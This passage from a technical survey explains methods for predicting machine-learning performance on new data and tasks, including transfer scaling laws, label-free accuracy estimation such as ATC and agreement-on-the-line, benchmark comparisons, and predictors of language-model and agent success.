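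With unlimited pretraining and 1,000 pieces of fine-tuning data, the formula gives a loss 0.11 above the lowest possible value for both the cat genome and the mathematics papers. Yet the model would have learned a great deal of mathematics from pretraining and may have learned almost nothing about the cat genome. The transfer gap measures how much a model still has to learn, which depends only partly on how different the tasks are.

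### Carrying a law from one dataset to another

Fitting a scaling law takes many training runs, so researchers would like to reuse one on new data. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, one of which was entirely code. They then paired models that had the same size and the same amount of training but different data. The losses of each pair followed a simple curve:

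loss on dataset 1 − E₁ = K × (loss on dataset 0 − E₀)^κ,

where E₀ and E₁ are the lowest possible losses on the two datasets. Suppose κ is 1, K is 0.5 and a model on dataset 0 is 1.0 above its lowest possible loss. A model of the same size trained on dataset 1 should then be 0.5 above its own.

With this curve, eight small training runs on a new dataset were enough to convert an existing scaling law into one for that dataset. The converted laws explained about 99 per cent of the variation in loss on each of the six datasets, almost as much as laws fitted to all 88 models. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 98 per cent.

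Brandfonbrener and colleagues also predicted the loss that larger models trained on new data would have on the right answers to multiple-choice tests. The average error was 1.6 per cent on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation of a text, and 10.2 per cent on a set of school science questions. A simple trend line through the eight small runs on the new data had errors of 1.7 and 14.3 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from those runs.

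Each point on that curve compares two models that learned separately, so the curve doesn't measure transfer between the datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied transfer by testing a single model on data it hadn't trained on. As models trained on English web text improved at English, their loss on code fell by less and less, and it levelled off well above the loss that a model trained on code can reach. The researchers had to test the models on code to plot this relationship.

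Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, ask when a scaling law fitted in one domain will hold in another. They begin with the standard form,

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the size of the model and D the amount of data. If a change to the data loses no information, they prove that α, β and E stay the same, given certain assumptions. Their experiments with scrambled text, images and speech agree closely. If the change does lose information, they let ρ stand for the share of useful information that survives. A lower ρ has two effects in their law. The model needs more data to reach the same precision, and the lowest possible loss goes up.

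They tested this by using a law fitted to web text to predict how models would learn from hospital discharge summaries. They treated the summaries as a simplified form of web text, with the same grammar but a smaller vocabulary and many stock phrases. They estimated ρ at 0.54 by comparing how much a file-compression program could shrink the two collections. They predicted a data exponent β of 0.321 and a lowest possible loss of 4.00. Training runs gave 0.325 and 4.41. Two rival laws gave 3.39 and 3.47 for the lowest loss.

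In a second test, Han and colleagues added noise to patients' vital signs and predicted the effect on models that estimate the risk of death. They describe their exponents as accurate to within 3 per cent, but the error was 5.5 per cent at the highest noise level.

The hospital example comes close to the kind of forecast that would be useful for distant tasks, because it needs only a sample of text from the target. But it assumes that the target resembles a version of the source with information removed, that both are the same kind of data, and that the constants describing the effect of lost information carry over. Han and colleagues consider this reasonable for web text and medical notes, doubtful for text and computer code, and outside the scope of their method for text and images. They also warn that the estimate of ρ may fail if the target contains information that the source lacks.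 Almost any distant task contains such information, including StarCraft II for an agent that knows only Dota 2.

Even when all the conditions hold, a shared scaling law doesn't imply transfer. Suppose someone replaces every word in a collection of English text with a different word, following a fixed code. No information is lost, so a new model should learn the coded text about as fast as the original. But a model already trained on ordinary English would predict the coded text badly until it was trained further. Han and colleagues predict how quickly a model will learn the target, but forecasting transfer requires predicting how much of what a model learned from the source applies to the target.

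### Constants that come from the target

In practice, the most reliable way to get the constants for a new pair is to run small experiments on it. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for six kinds of medical scan in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*. They trained small models on each kind, tested them on all the others, and calculated how many target scans each source scan was worth. For a model learning abdominal MRI, an abdominal CT scan was worth 0.56 of an MRI scan. For a model learning abdominal CT, an abdominal MRI scan was worth 0.42 of a CT scan. For a model learning head and neck PET, a CT scan was worth only 0.04 of a PET scan.

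Lee and colleagues used runs on up to 100,000 scans to predict the loss at 200,000 to within 1.2 per cent. They also used the values to choose a better mixture of training scans. The method is a good way to avoid an expensive mistake, but six kinds of scan already require 36 sets of experiments.

Hernandez and colleagues had to fine-tune on Python to find the constants for Python, and Barnett had to fine-tune on the cat genome to learn that its gap was small. If one agent could play both Dota 2 and StarCraft II, researchers could give a Dota 2 agent and an untrained agent the same short periods of practice at StarCraft II and extrapolate from the difference. The forecast might be good if transfer between the games were as regular as it is for text or scans, but researchers could make it only after the agents had practised StarCraft II.

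Researchers would need a rule that predicts the constants from descriptions of the two tasks to do without the trial runs. Languages are the best place to look for one, because the descriptions and many of the measurements already exist. So far, researchers can use the descriptions to shorten a list of candidate sources. The descriptions would not have led them to choose Hungarian as a source for Bengali, and researchers can't use them to predict how many characters of Bengali that choice would save.

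## Estimating a fixed model's accuracy on new data

A hospital that buys a finished tumour classifier needs to know how often it will be right about the hospital's own patients, not how much one training task helps with another. The hospital has plenty of scans from these patients but no confirmed diagnoses to check the classifier's answers against. Several methods estimate accuracy in this situation using the model, labelled data from the original setting and unlabelled data from the new one. They produce a percentage, but it depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

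### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B, and each makes up half of the source data. The right label is 1 for 90 per cent of type A and 30 per cent of type B. A model that always answers 1 on A and 0 on B is right 90 per cent of the time on A and 70 per cent on B, or 80 per cent overall. In the new setting, the inputs are unlabelled and 70 per cent of them are type A.

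If only the inputs shifted, each type of input has the same mix of labels as before, so the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84 per cent.

If only the label frequencies shifted, the mix of types within each label stayed the same. In the source data, 75 per cent of inputs labelled 1 are type A, compared with 12.5 per cent of those labelled 0. With these shares fixed, type A can make up 70 per cent of the new data only if 92 per cent of the new labels are 1. The model is right about type A inputs labelled 1 (0.92 × 75 = 69 per cent of the total) and type B inputs labelled 0 (0.08 × 87.5 = 7 per cent), so its accuracy is 76 per cent.

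| | If only the inputs shifted | If only the label frequencies shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type A with label 1 | 90% | 98.6% |
| Share of type B with label 1 | 30% | 76.7% |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 76% |

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. A million more inputs would make the 70 per cent figure more precise but would not show which column is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that give a set of possible labels instead of one. If the labels could depend on the inputs in any way, the model's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

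The example follows one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the new inputs, one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift fixes how labels depend on inputs in the new setting. If two different labelling rules both fit the evidence, they disagree on some inputs, and a classifier that follows one rule on those inputs will have a different accuracy under the other. Identifying accuracy is therefore as hard as identifying the best possible classifier, and no method can work for every kind of shift. The term λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues has the same problem, as *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

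A few labels can help show whether the inputs or the label frequencies have shifted. Among 20 new inputs of type B, about 6 would have label 1 if only the inputs had shifted, and about 15 if only the label frequencies had. But this works only if someone knows that these are the two possibilities.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show the same ambiguity in data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault has replaced some users' activity with zeros, which is unrelated to whether they will cancel. They simulated both causes and tried two estimators of the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cancellations against false alarms. One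 estimator reweights users in the old data to match the new activity levels, which assumes that behaviour changed. The other uses optimal transport to match users in the old data with users in the new data and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the records changed.

| What really changed | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport | Error of assuming no change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
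| Users' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each estimator was accurate when its assumption was true and less accurate than assuming no change when it was false. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than either estimator. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the database for faults, which provides information missing from the data.

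Some useful assumptions don't require the new data to resemble the old. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that each input has three parts that are independent of one another once the label is known. In a simplified example, there are two equally common labels, and three detectors each look at one part and make their mistakes independently. If the detectors are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of inputs. The other two pairs agree on 66 and 62 per cent. Someone who knows only these three rates can solve for the three accuracies, however far the new data are from the training data.

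But there is a second solution, in which the detectors are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, because we cannot tell from unlabelled data whether two labels have swapped meanings. Steinhardt and Liang have to assume that the model has the labels the right way round, which is usually safe for a familiar task but not for a new one.

### Using the model's confidence

Most classifiers give each possible label a probability, and the highest of these can serve as the model's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new data. In the example above, a model with 90 per cent confidence on type A and 70 per cent on type B would have an average of 84 per cent. That is correct if only the inputs shifted, and eight points too high if only the label frequencies did, so the estimate relies on an assumption about what shifted.

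Real networks are also often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues try to correct for this with average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source examples held out from training. Suppose that it gets 800 out of 1,000 right.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 800 of these examples exceed, say 0.75.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled new data and count how many examples exceed 0.75. If 6,500 out of 10,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 65 per cent.

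The 800 examples above the threshold may not be the 800 the model got right. The two counts match because there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. ATC gives the correct accuracy on new data if these two groups are also equal in size in that data, which nobody can check without labels.

This often holds well enough when the new data differ only slightly from the training data. On new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. This version of ATC measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities instead of using only the highest one. BREEDS is a set of four tests built from ImageNet in which the classes stay the same but the kinds of object within them are new, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. There,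 ATC's average errors rose to between 7 and 18 points, though it was still better than the other methods that Garg and colleagues tried.

One way to try to improve such estimates is to learn from past shifts. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating drops in confidence to accuracy, using labelled examples of shifts that involved familiar kinds of animal. On unfamiliar kinds of animal, fitting the line reduced the average error of estimates based on confidence drops from 24 points to 13, but ATC had an error of 10 without such fitting. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends the idea by learning from the labelled results of many models to estimate the accuracy of a new model, but the method still needs past shifts that resemble the next shift.

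In some applications, the right assumption is fairly clear. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the frequency of each label in the training data as a reference for later data, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate. That reference makes sense as long as each kind of object appears about as often as it did in the training data.

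### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Other methods rely on regularities across many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on the source. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, although the bounds based on distance allow them to scatter widely. The line explained between 94 and 99.7 per cent of the variation for most of the dataset pairs listed in the paper. Changing a model's design, size or training time moved it along the line but not off it.

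The axes use a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. Each accuracy becomes the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.645. For CIFAR-10.1, a new set of test images made by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible, the line has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the line gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, or about 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

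This line can predict the accuracy of any similar model, but fitting it requires labels from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for those labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong, on the source data and on the new data. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts an accuracy of about 89 per cent for the same model, one point away from the prediction made with labels.

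The basic method has three steps:

1. Collect several networks trained on the same task, and measure the agreement between each pair on source data and on new data.
2. Fit a line to these pairs on the probit scale.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

A refined version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error was 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight datasets where the linear relationships hold, and 3.9 on the eighth. It works reasonably well with copies of a single network saved at different stages of training, so a user does not have to train dozens of models.

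For some shifts, the models' accuracies don't fall on a line. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples, the new data come from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50 per cent, no better than chance, and 95 per cent at the new one. Agreement doesn't fall on a line there either, which warns the user that accuracy may not. The refined method had an average error of about 5 points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, while ATC had an average error of about 12 points on each.

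This check is the most useful feature of the method, but the result of Garg and colleagues still applies to it. If every label in the new setting changed its meaning, the networks would agree with one another just as often, and the line would fit just as well. Baek and colleagues present the match between the two lines as a pattern in the networks and datasets they tested, and explicitly do not call it universal.

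The networks' mistakes also have to be different enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested copies of one pretrained model after light fine-tuning. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their fine-tuning data agreed too often on new data, which made them look more accurate than they were. Starting each copy with a different random final layer fixed much of the problem. For a model classifying distorted CIFAR-10 images, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 37 to 15 per cent of the true accuracy.

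Networks can also agree because they have all learned the same misleading shortcut. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that when such shortcuts are present, estimates based on agreement will be systematically too high.

### How the line can reverse

When the line has a positive slope, improving a model on the source data also improves it elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the slope can turn negative when a model memorises wrong labels.

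In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is less than 5, in images where colour was a partial clue to the label. They changed some of the training labels at random and trained until the networks reproduced every label, right or wrong. In the new data, all the labels were right and colour was a weaker clue. Networks that did better on the source distribution also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

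Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images with a label-noise rate of 0.5 and a link between region and label. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from memorising everything.

To memorise a mislabelled digit, a network has to use something other than the digit's shape, such as stray details of the image. Sanyal and colleagues call these nuisance features. Suppose a simple model adds up weighted features, including 100 nuisance features with a weight of 0.05 each, and answers 1 if the total is positive. It correctly classifies an example whose total is 2. In the source data, the nuisance features vary independently around zero, with a typical size of 1, so together they usually change the total by only about 0.5.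 If each one drops by 0.5 in the new setting, the total falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, to −0.5, and the model gives the wrong answer.

This illustrates the three conditions in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem. The model has to give the nuisance features enough weight, the shift has to push those features in a direction that hurts the model, and many examples have to be close enough to the boundary for the shift to change their predicted labels. More data can make the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on the source data and lowered it on the new data.

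Accuracy on the source data and accuracy on new data can be negatively correlated even without artificial noise. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report this for several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In these cases, choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would miss the best models for the new data.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

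Until recently, researchers tested these methods on different models and datasets, which made the results hard to compare. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if this was above 0.7. These are some of the results:

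| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and so on | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | The same | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | The same | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | The same | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 9 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 5 |
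| DomainNet | Artistic style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.19 | 2 |
| CelebA | Mix of men and women | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 | 1 |

The first four datasets contain synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often. Nine of the ten methods were effective on the two CIFAR sets, but far fewer were effective on the two ImageNet sets, where Yu and colleagues used only the most severe corruption. On 19 of the other 25 datasets, fewer than half of the methods were effective.

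The averages make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because one method tended to give worse models better scores on most datasets. Agreement, the best method, was effective on 16 of those 25 datasets, so using it would work much better than the averages suggest. But it failed on others, including the medical datasets Camelyon17 and CheXpert, where it tended to rank worse models above better ones.

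Rank correlation is also a lenient test, since it ignores how far off the estimates are. When models' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their source accuracy, ranking them by source accuracy alone would also do well, without using any new data.

The successes and failures fit the theory. Yu and colleagues suggest that methods do well on NICO++ because the change of background alters the inputs much more than the rule linking them to labels. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models learn this association and classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will count these mistakes as correct answers. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups of PACS without such a misleading association, the methods worked about as well as usual or better.

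### When the task changes

In all 29 datasets, the model performs the same task it was trained on. The images may come from a different camera, year or hospital, but the labels keep their meaning. Where the old and new label sets differed, Yu and colleagues kept only the labels common to both. For example, they used only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 object types that ImageNet also includes. These shifts in the inputs are difficult, but they are very small changes compared with replacing the task.

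Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent accurate at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Someone then uses its two answers on the same reviews to guess whether each reviewer bought the product on a weekday or at a weekend. The inputs, the model's answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models all stay the same. ATC and the agreement method would therefore still estimate about 95 per cent, although the true accuracy might be close to chance.

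Like transferability scores, these methods need a fixed set of examples, so they cannot estimate how well the Dota 2 agent would play StarCraft II. They also estimate the share of separate inputs a model gets right, whereas success in StarCraft II means winning a whole match.

Language models avoid part of this problem because they can answer a new kind of question in the same format. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to adjust the confidence of reasoning models without labelled answers. The method worked fairly well when the test questions were in different languages from those used for the adjustment, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assign to their own words. But the method's formal guarantee does not hold under such a shift. When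 the type of mathematics problem changed, a variant that combined agreement with those probabilities did worse than the probabilities alone.

The correct answer may also depend on facts that are missing from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that ignoring such factors can make estimates of performance in a new domain too optimistic. For example, two customers might send a support service the same message but need different answers because they have different contracts. If the contract for which the model's reply is wrong becomes more common, the model's accuracy can fall while the messages, its replies and its confidence stay the same.

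## Predicting success on new tasks from past test results

Language models can attempt thousands of tasks in the same format, so researchers can look for patterns in what a model gets right. They describe each task by the abilities it demands and each model by the abilities it has, then predict success if the model has enough of each ability the task demands. Because this method doesn't measure the distance between tasks, researchers can add a new task by describing its demands, without comparing it to every earlier task.

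This approach predicts how well a finished model will do, not how much a particular piece of training changed its performance. To forecast transfer this way, a researcher would have to predict the scores of two models, one with the source training and one without, and subtract one from the other. If each prediction can be off by five points, the difference can be off by ten.

### Rating questions and models

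*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences or everyday life. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

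Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with a written description and three sample questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample of questions, they compared its ratings with a consensus of five people. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

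They then measured the abilities of 15 language models:

1. Give the model all the questions and mark its answers.
2. Choose one scale and group the questions by level, leaving out any question that demands more on another scale. If a level 3 science question also needs level 4 logic, a wrong answer says little about the model's science.
3. Calculate the share of right answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
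4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's ability on that scale.

For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of the natural sciences, the second step left about 3,800 questions. The model answered 62 per cent of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. An ordinary benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which is one reason it is a poor predictor of scores on other benchmarks.

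Estimates of abilities above 5 are less certain because few questions are that hard. Where data are missing, the shape of the curve depends partly on the method's assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

### From ratings to predictions

The simplest way to predict a result is to compare the model's abilities with the question's demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their main tests, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a separate random forest for each language model. Each forest takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. It learns from the model's results on other questions and doesn't use the fitted abilities.

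Zhou and colleagues report two measures of how good these predictions are. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates, so 0.01 means one percentage point.

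| Questions used for testing | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the fitting | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the fitting | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question ordered questions equally well, though its calibration error was 0.04. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on the left-out tasks and much further on the left-out benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new material better than question wording does.

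This predictor comes closer to the forecast described at the start than most of the tools so far. It needs the target questions but not their answers or any trial runs, and it gives a probability that people can check. But the drop in AUROC to 0.75 removes about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The loss was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the models that matter most now. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

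A calibration error of 0.04 also isn't a margin of error for the next benchmark. If predictions are ten points too high on one benchmark and ten points too low on another, pooling the questions can cancel the errors.

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to gaps in the data. Many benchmarks combine demands in ways the others don't, so leaving one out leaves part of the range with no data. There were also too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. They hypothesise that better coverage would make arbitrary new tasks as predictable as familiar ones.

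Such coverage is hard to get from existing tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to jobs. No question in its collection reaches level 5 on any scale, and only a small proportion reach level 4, so no past result shows how a model would perform in a job that demands level 5. Every question requires some language ability, but 97 per cent require only level 1 or 2. Researchers also have little basis for estimating an ability when nearly all the questions demand similarly low levels of it.

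### Using fewer abilities

Factor models work in the opposite direction. Researchers begin with a table of many models' scores on many tests and look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would reproduce it. With a single factor, the model might be

score on a test = a + b × ability,

where each test has its own a and b. If a is 20 and b is 10 for some test, a model with an ability of 5 should score 70.

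The formula can fill gaps in the table. If a new model has taken nine tests out of ten, those scores give an estimate of its ability, which can be used to estimate its tenth score. But a and b come from the scores of models that have already taken the test, so the formula can't predict results on a test that no model has taken. That would require a rule for deriving a and b from a description of the test, and demand ratings are an attempt to provide one.

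Zhou and colleagues also object that the factors depend on which models and tests are in the table, and that the factors researchers found in language models changed within a few months. Their own method estimates abilities from one model's results at a time, so adding other models doesn't change the estimates. However, they found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set. This fits the view that a few abilities explain most results, at least on these benchmarks.

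The research organisation METR rates tasks on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, much as Zhou and colleagues define an ability by a 50 per cent success rate. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR compared horizons for different kinds of work. The best models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface.

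A model with a 100-minute horizon in software should succeed more often than not on a 30-minute software task. If its horizon for computer use is only two minutes, 50 times shorter, it will usually fail a 30-minute computer-use task. Task length alone therefore can't predict success in a new domain. However, METR found that horizons in these domains were growing at similar rates, so someone who measured the horizon in a new domain once might be able to project it forward. They would still have to test models in that domain to get the starting level.

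### Predictors that learn from agents' runs

Agents are harder to predict than models that answer single questions, because one task can involve dozens of actions and replies. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a network to recognise whether an agent's run is succeeding. The network, called an encoder, turns the record of the agent's actions and their results into a list of numbers. For a new task, the researchers gave the encoder four successful and four failed runs, then checked which group each further run was closer to.

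They used three benchmarks and measured how well the method told successes from failures on tasks outside the training set:

| Benchmark | AUROC, encoder trained on this benchmark | AUROC, encoder trained only on other benchmarks | AUROC, untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Calling software functions | 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

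The untrained encoder has random weights, so its only information comes from the eight labelled runs and the text representations it receives as input. Training it on other benchmarks made the results worse. Gill and colleagues conclude that this training overwrites useful information that random weights preserve, and they advise against using such a predictor in an unfamiliar domain.

The encoder's predictions held up much better with a new agent than with a new kind of work. After training on runs by two agents, it had an average AUROC of about 0.84 on a third, compared with about 0.86 when the third agent's runs were in the training data. But the method cannot predict success before the first attempt at a new task, because it needs labelled runs of that task and at least the beginning of the run it is predicting.

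Some of the remaining error is due to chance. In the medical benchmark, Gill and colleagues repeatedly returned agents to the moment before diagnosis and let them answer again. In between 17 and 34 per cent of runs for the three main agents, the same consultation produced a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the figure was 3 per cent. A more consistent model is easier to predict on tasks like this, though it may be consistently wrong.

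In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the change in an agent's performance when it is given a skill. A skill here is a set of written instructions, such as a procedure for a medical calculation. The skill's gain is the agent's success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it. This has the same form as transfer, although the agent gets no training.

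One method predicts how much using skills will help on a new task by averaging the gains from up to six similar past tasks in the same family, giving closer tasks more weight. If three past tasks have gains of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted gain is 0.3. In tests on five benchmarks with three agents, using skills only where the predicted gain was positive raised success by an average of 4.3 percentage points over using them equally often on randomly chosen tasks. Identifying the kinds of task on which skills help accounted for 3.7 points of this, and choosing between tasks of the same kind added the other 0.6.

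In a stronger test, Xu and colleagues also made predictions for one agent before running it on new tasks. AUROC measures how well the predictions separated tasks on which the skill helped from the rest, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.75 for questions that require tools and 0.72 for medical calculations, both from families with past results. For programming tasks from BigCodeBench, it was 0.72 when each family had 20 past tasks, but only 0.502 on a later sample that followed the natural mix of the remaining programming tasks.

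The agent's success rate on those tasks was still seven percentage points higher than it would have been without skills. The skills helped often enough that even choosing poorly where to use them was better than never using them. Someone who saw only the higher success rate could wrongly conclude that the predictions worked.

Xu and colleagues prove that predicting whether a skill will help with a new task requires some assumption linking old tasks to new ones, because the record of past tasks could be identical whether the skill helps with the new task or harms it. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. In practice, Xu and colleagues assume that tasks with similar descriptions benefit similarly from a skill, but a request to define a medical quantity and a request to convert its units can look alike even if a calculator helps only with the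 second.

### Forecasting other features of a run

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many tokens an agent will use, which largely determines its cost, rather than whether it will succeed. On types of task missing from the predictor's training data, its average error was larger than that of the agent's own language model, by 31 per cent for single calls and 47 per cent for the rest of a task. After adaptation on 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 18 and 15 per cent smaller than the language model's, respectively.

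Ouyang and colleagues also give ranges that should contain the true cost 90 per cent of the time. In repeated runs from familiar benchmarks, the ranges they set before a task began contained the true cost 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the language model's own ranges. Their ranges were therefore too narrow even without a change of benchmark.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) trains "behaviour forecasters" for reasoning models. A forecaster is given one complete answer, including the reasoning, and predicts either how often the model would give the same answer again or how much the answer depends on each part of the question. On familiar kinds of question, it did better than two much larger language models given the same text.

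Levy and colleagues then left out one of their three datasets at a time, trained the forecaster on the other two, and tested it before and after fine-tuning on the missing one. The numbers are rank correlations between forecasts and measured behaviour:

| Dataset left out | Dependence on parts of the question, before | After | Repeating the answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about facts in Wikipedia | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
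| Artificial logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Forecasts of how the answer depends on the question carried over fairly well, even before fine-tuning, but forecasts of whether the model would repeat its answer hardly carried over to the logic puzzles or the word problems. How reliable a forecaster is on new data therefore depends on which behaviour it predicts. All three datasets consist of reasoning questions with short answers, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well the method works on substantially different tasks.

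### General abilities or familiar tasks

The optimistic reading of these results is that a few general abilities explain most of a model's successes and failures, so its performance on a new task is largely predictable once someone has rated the task's demands. The predictions may instead work because the new test questions resemble the ones used for fitting, in which case they will fail on very different tasks.

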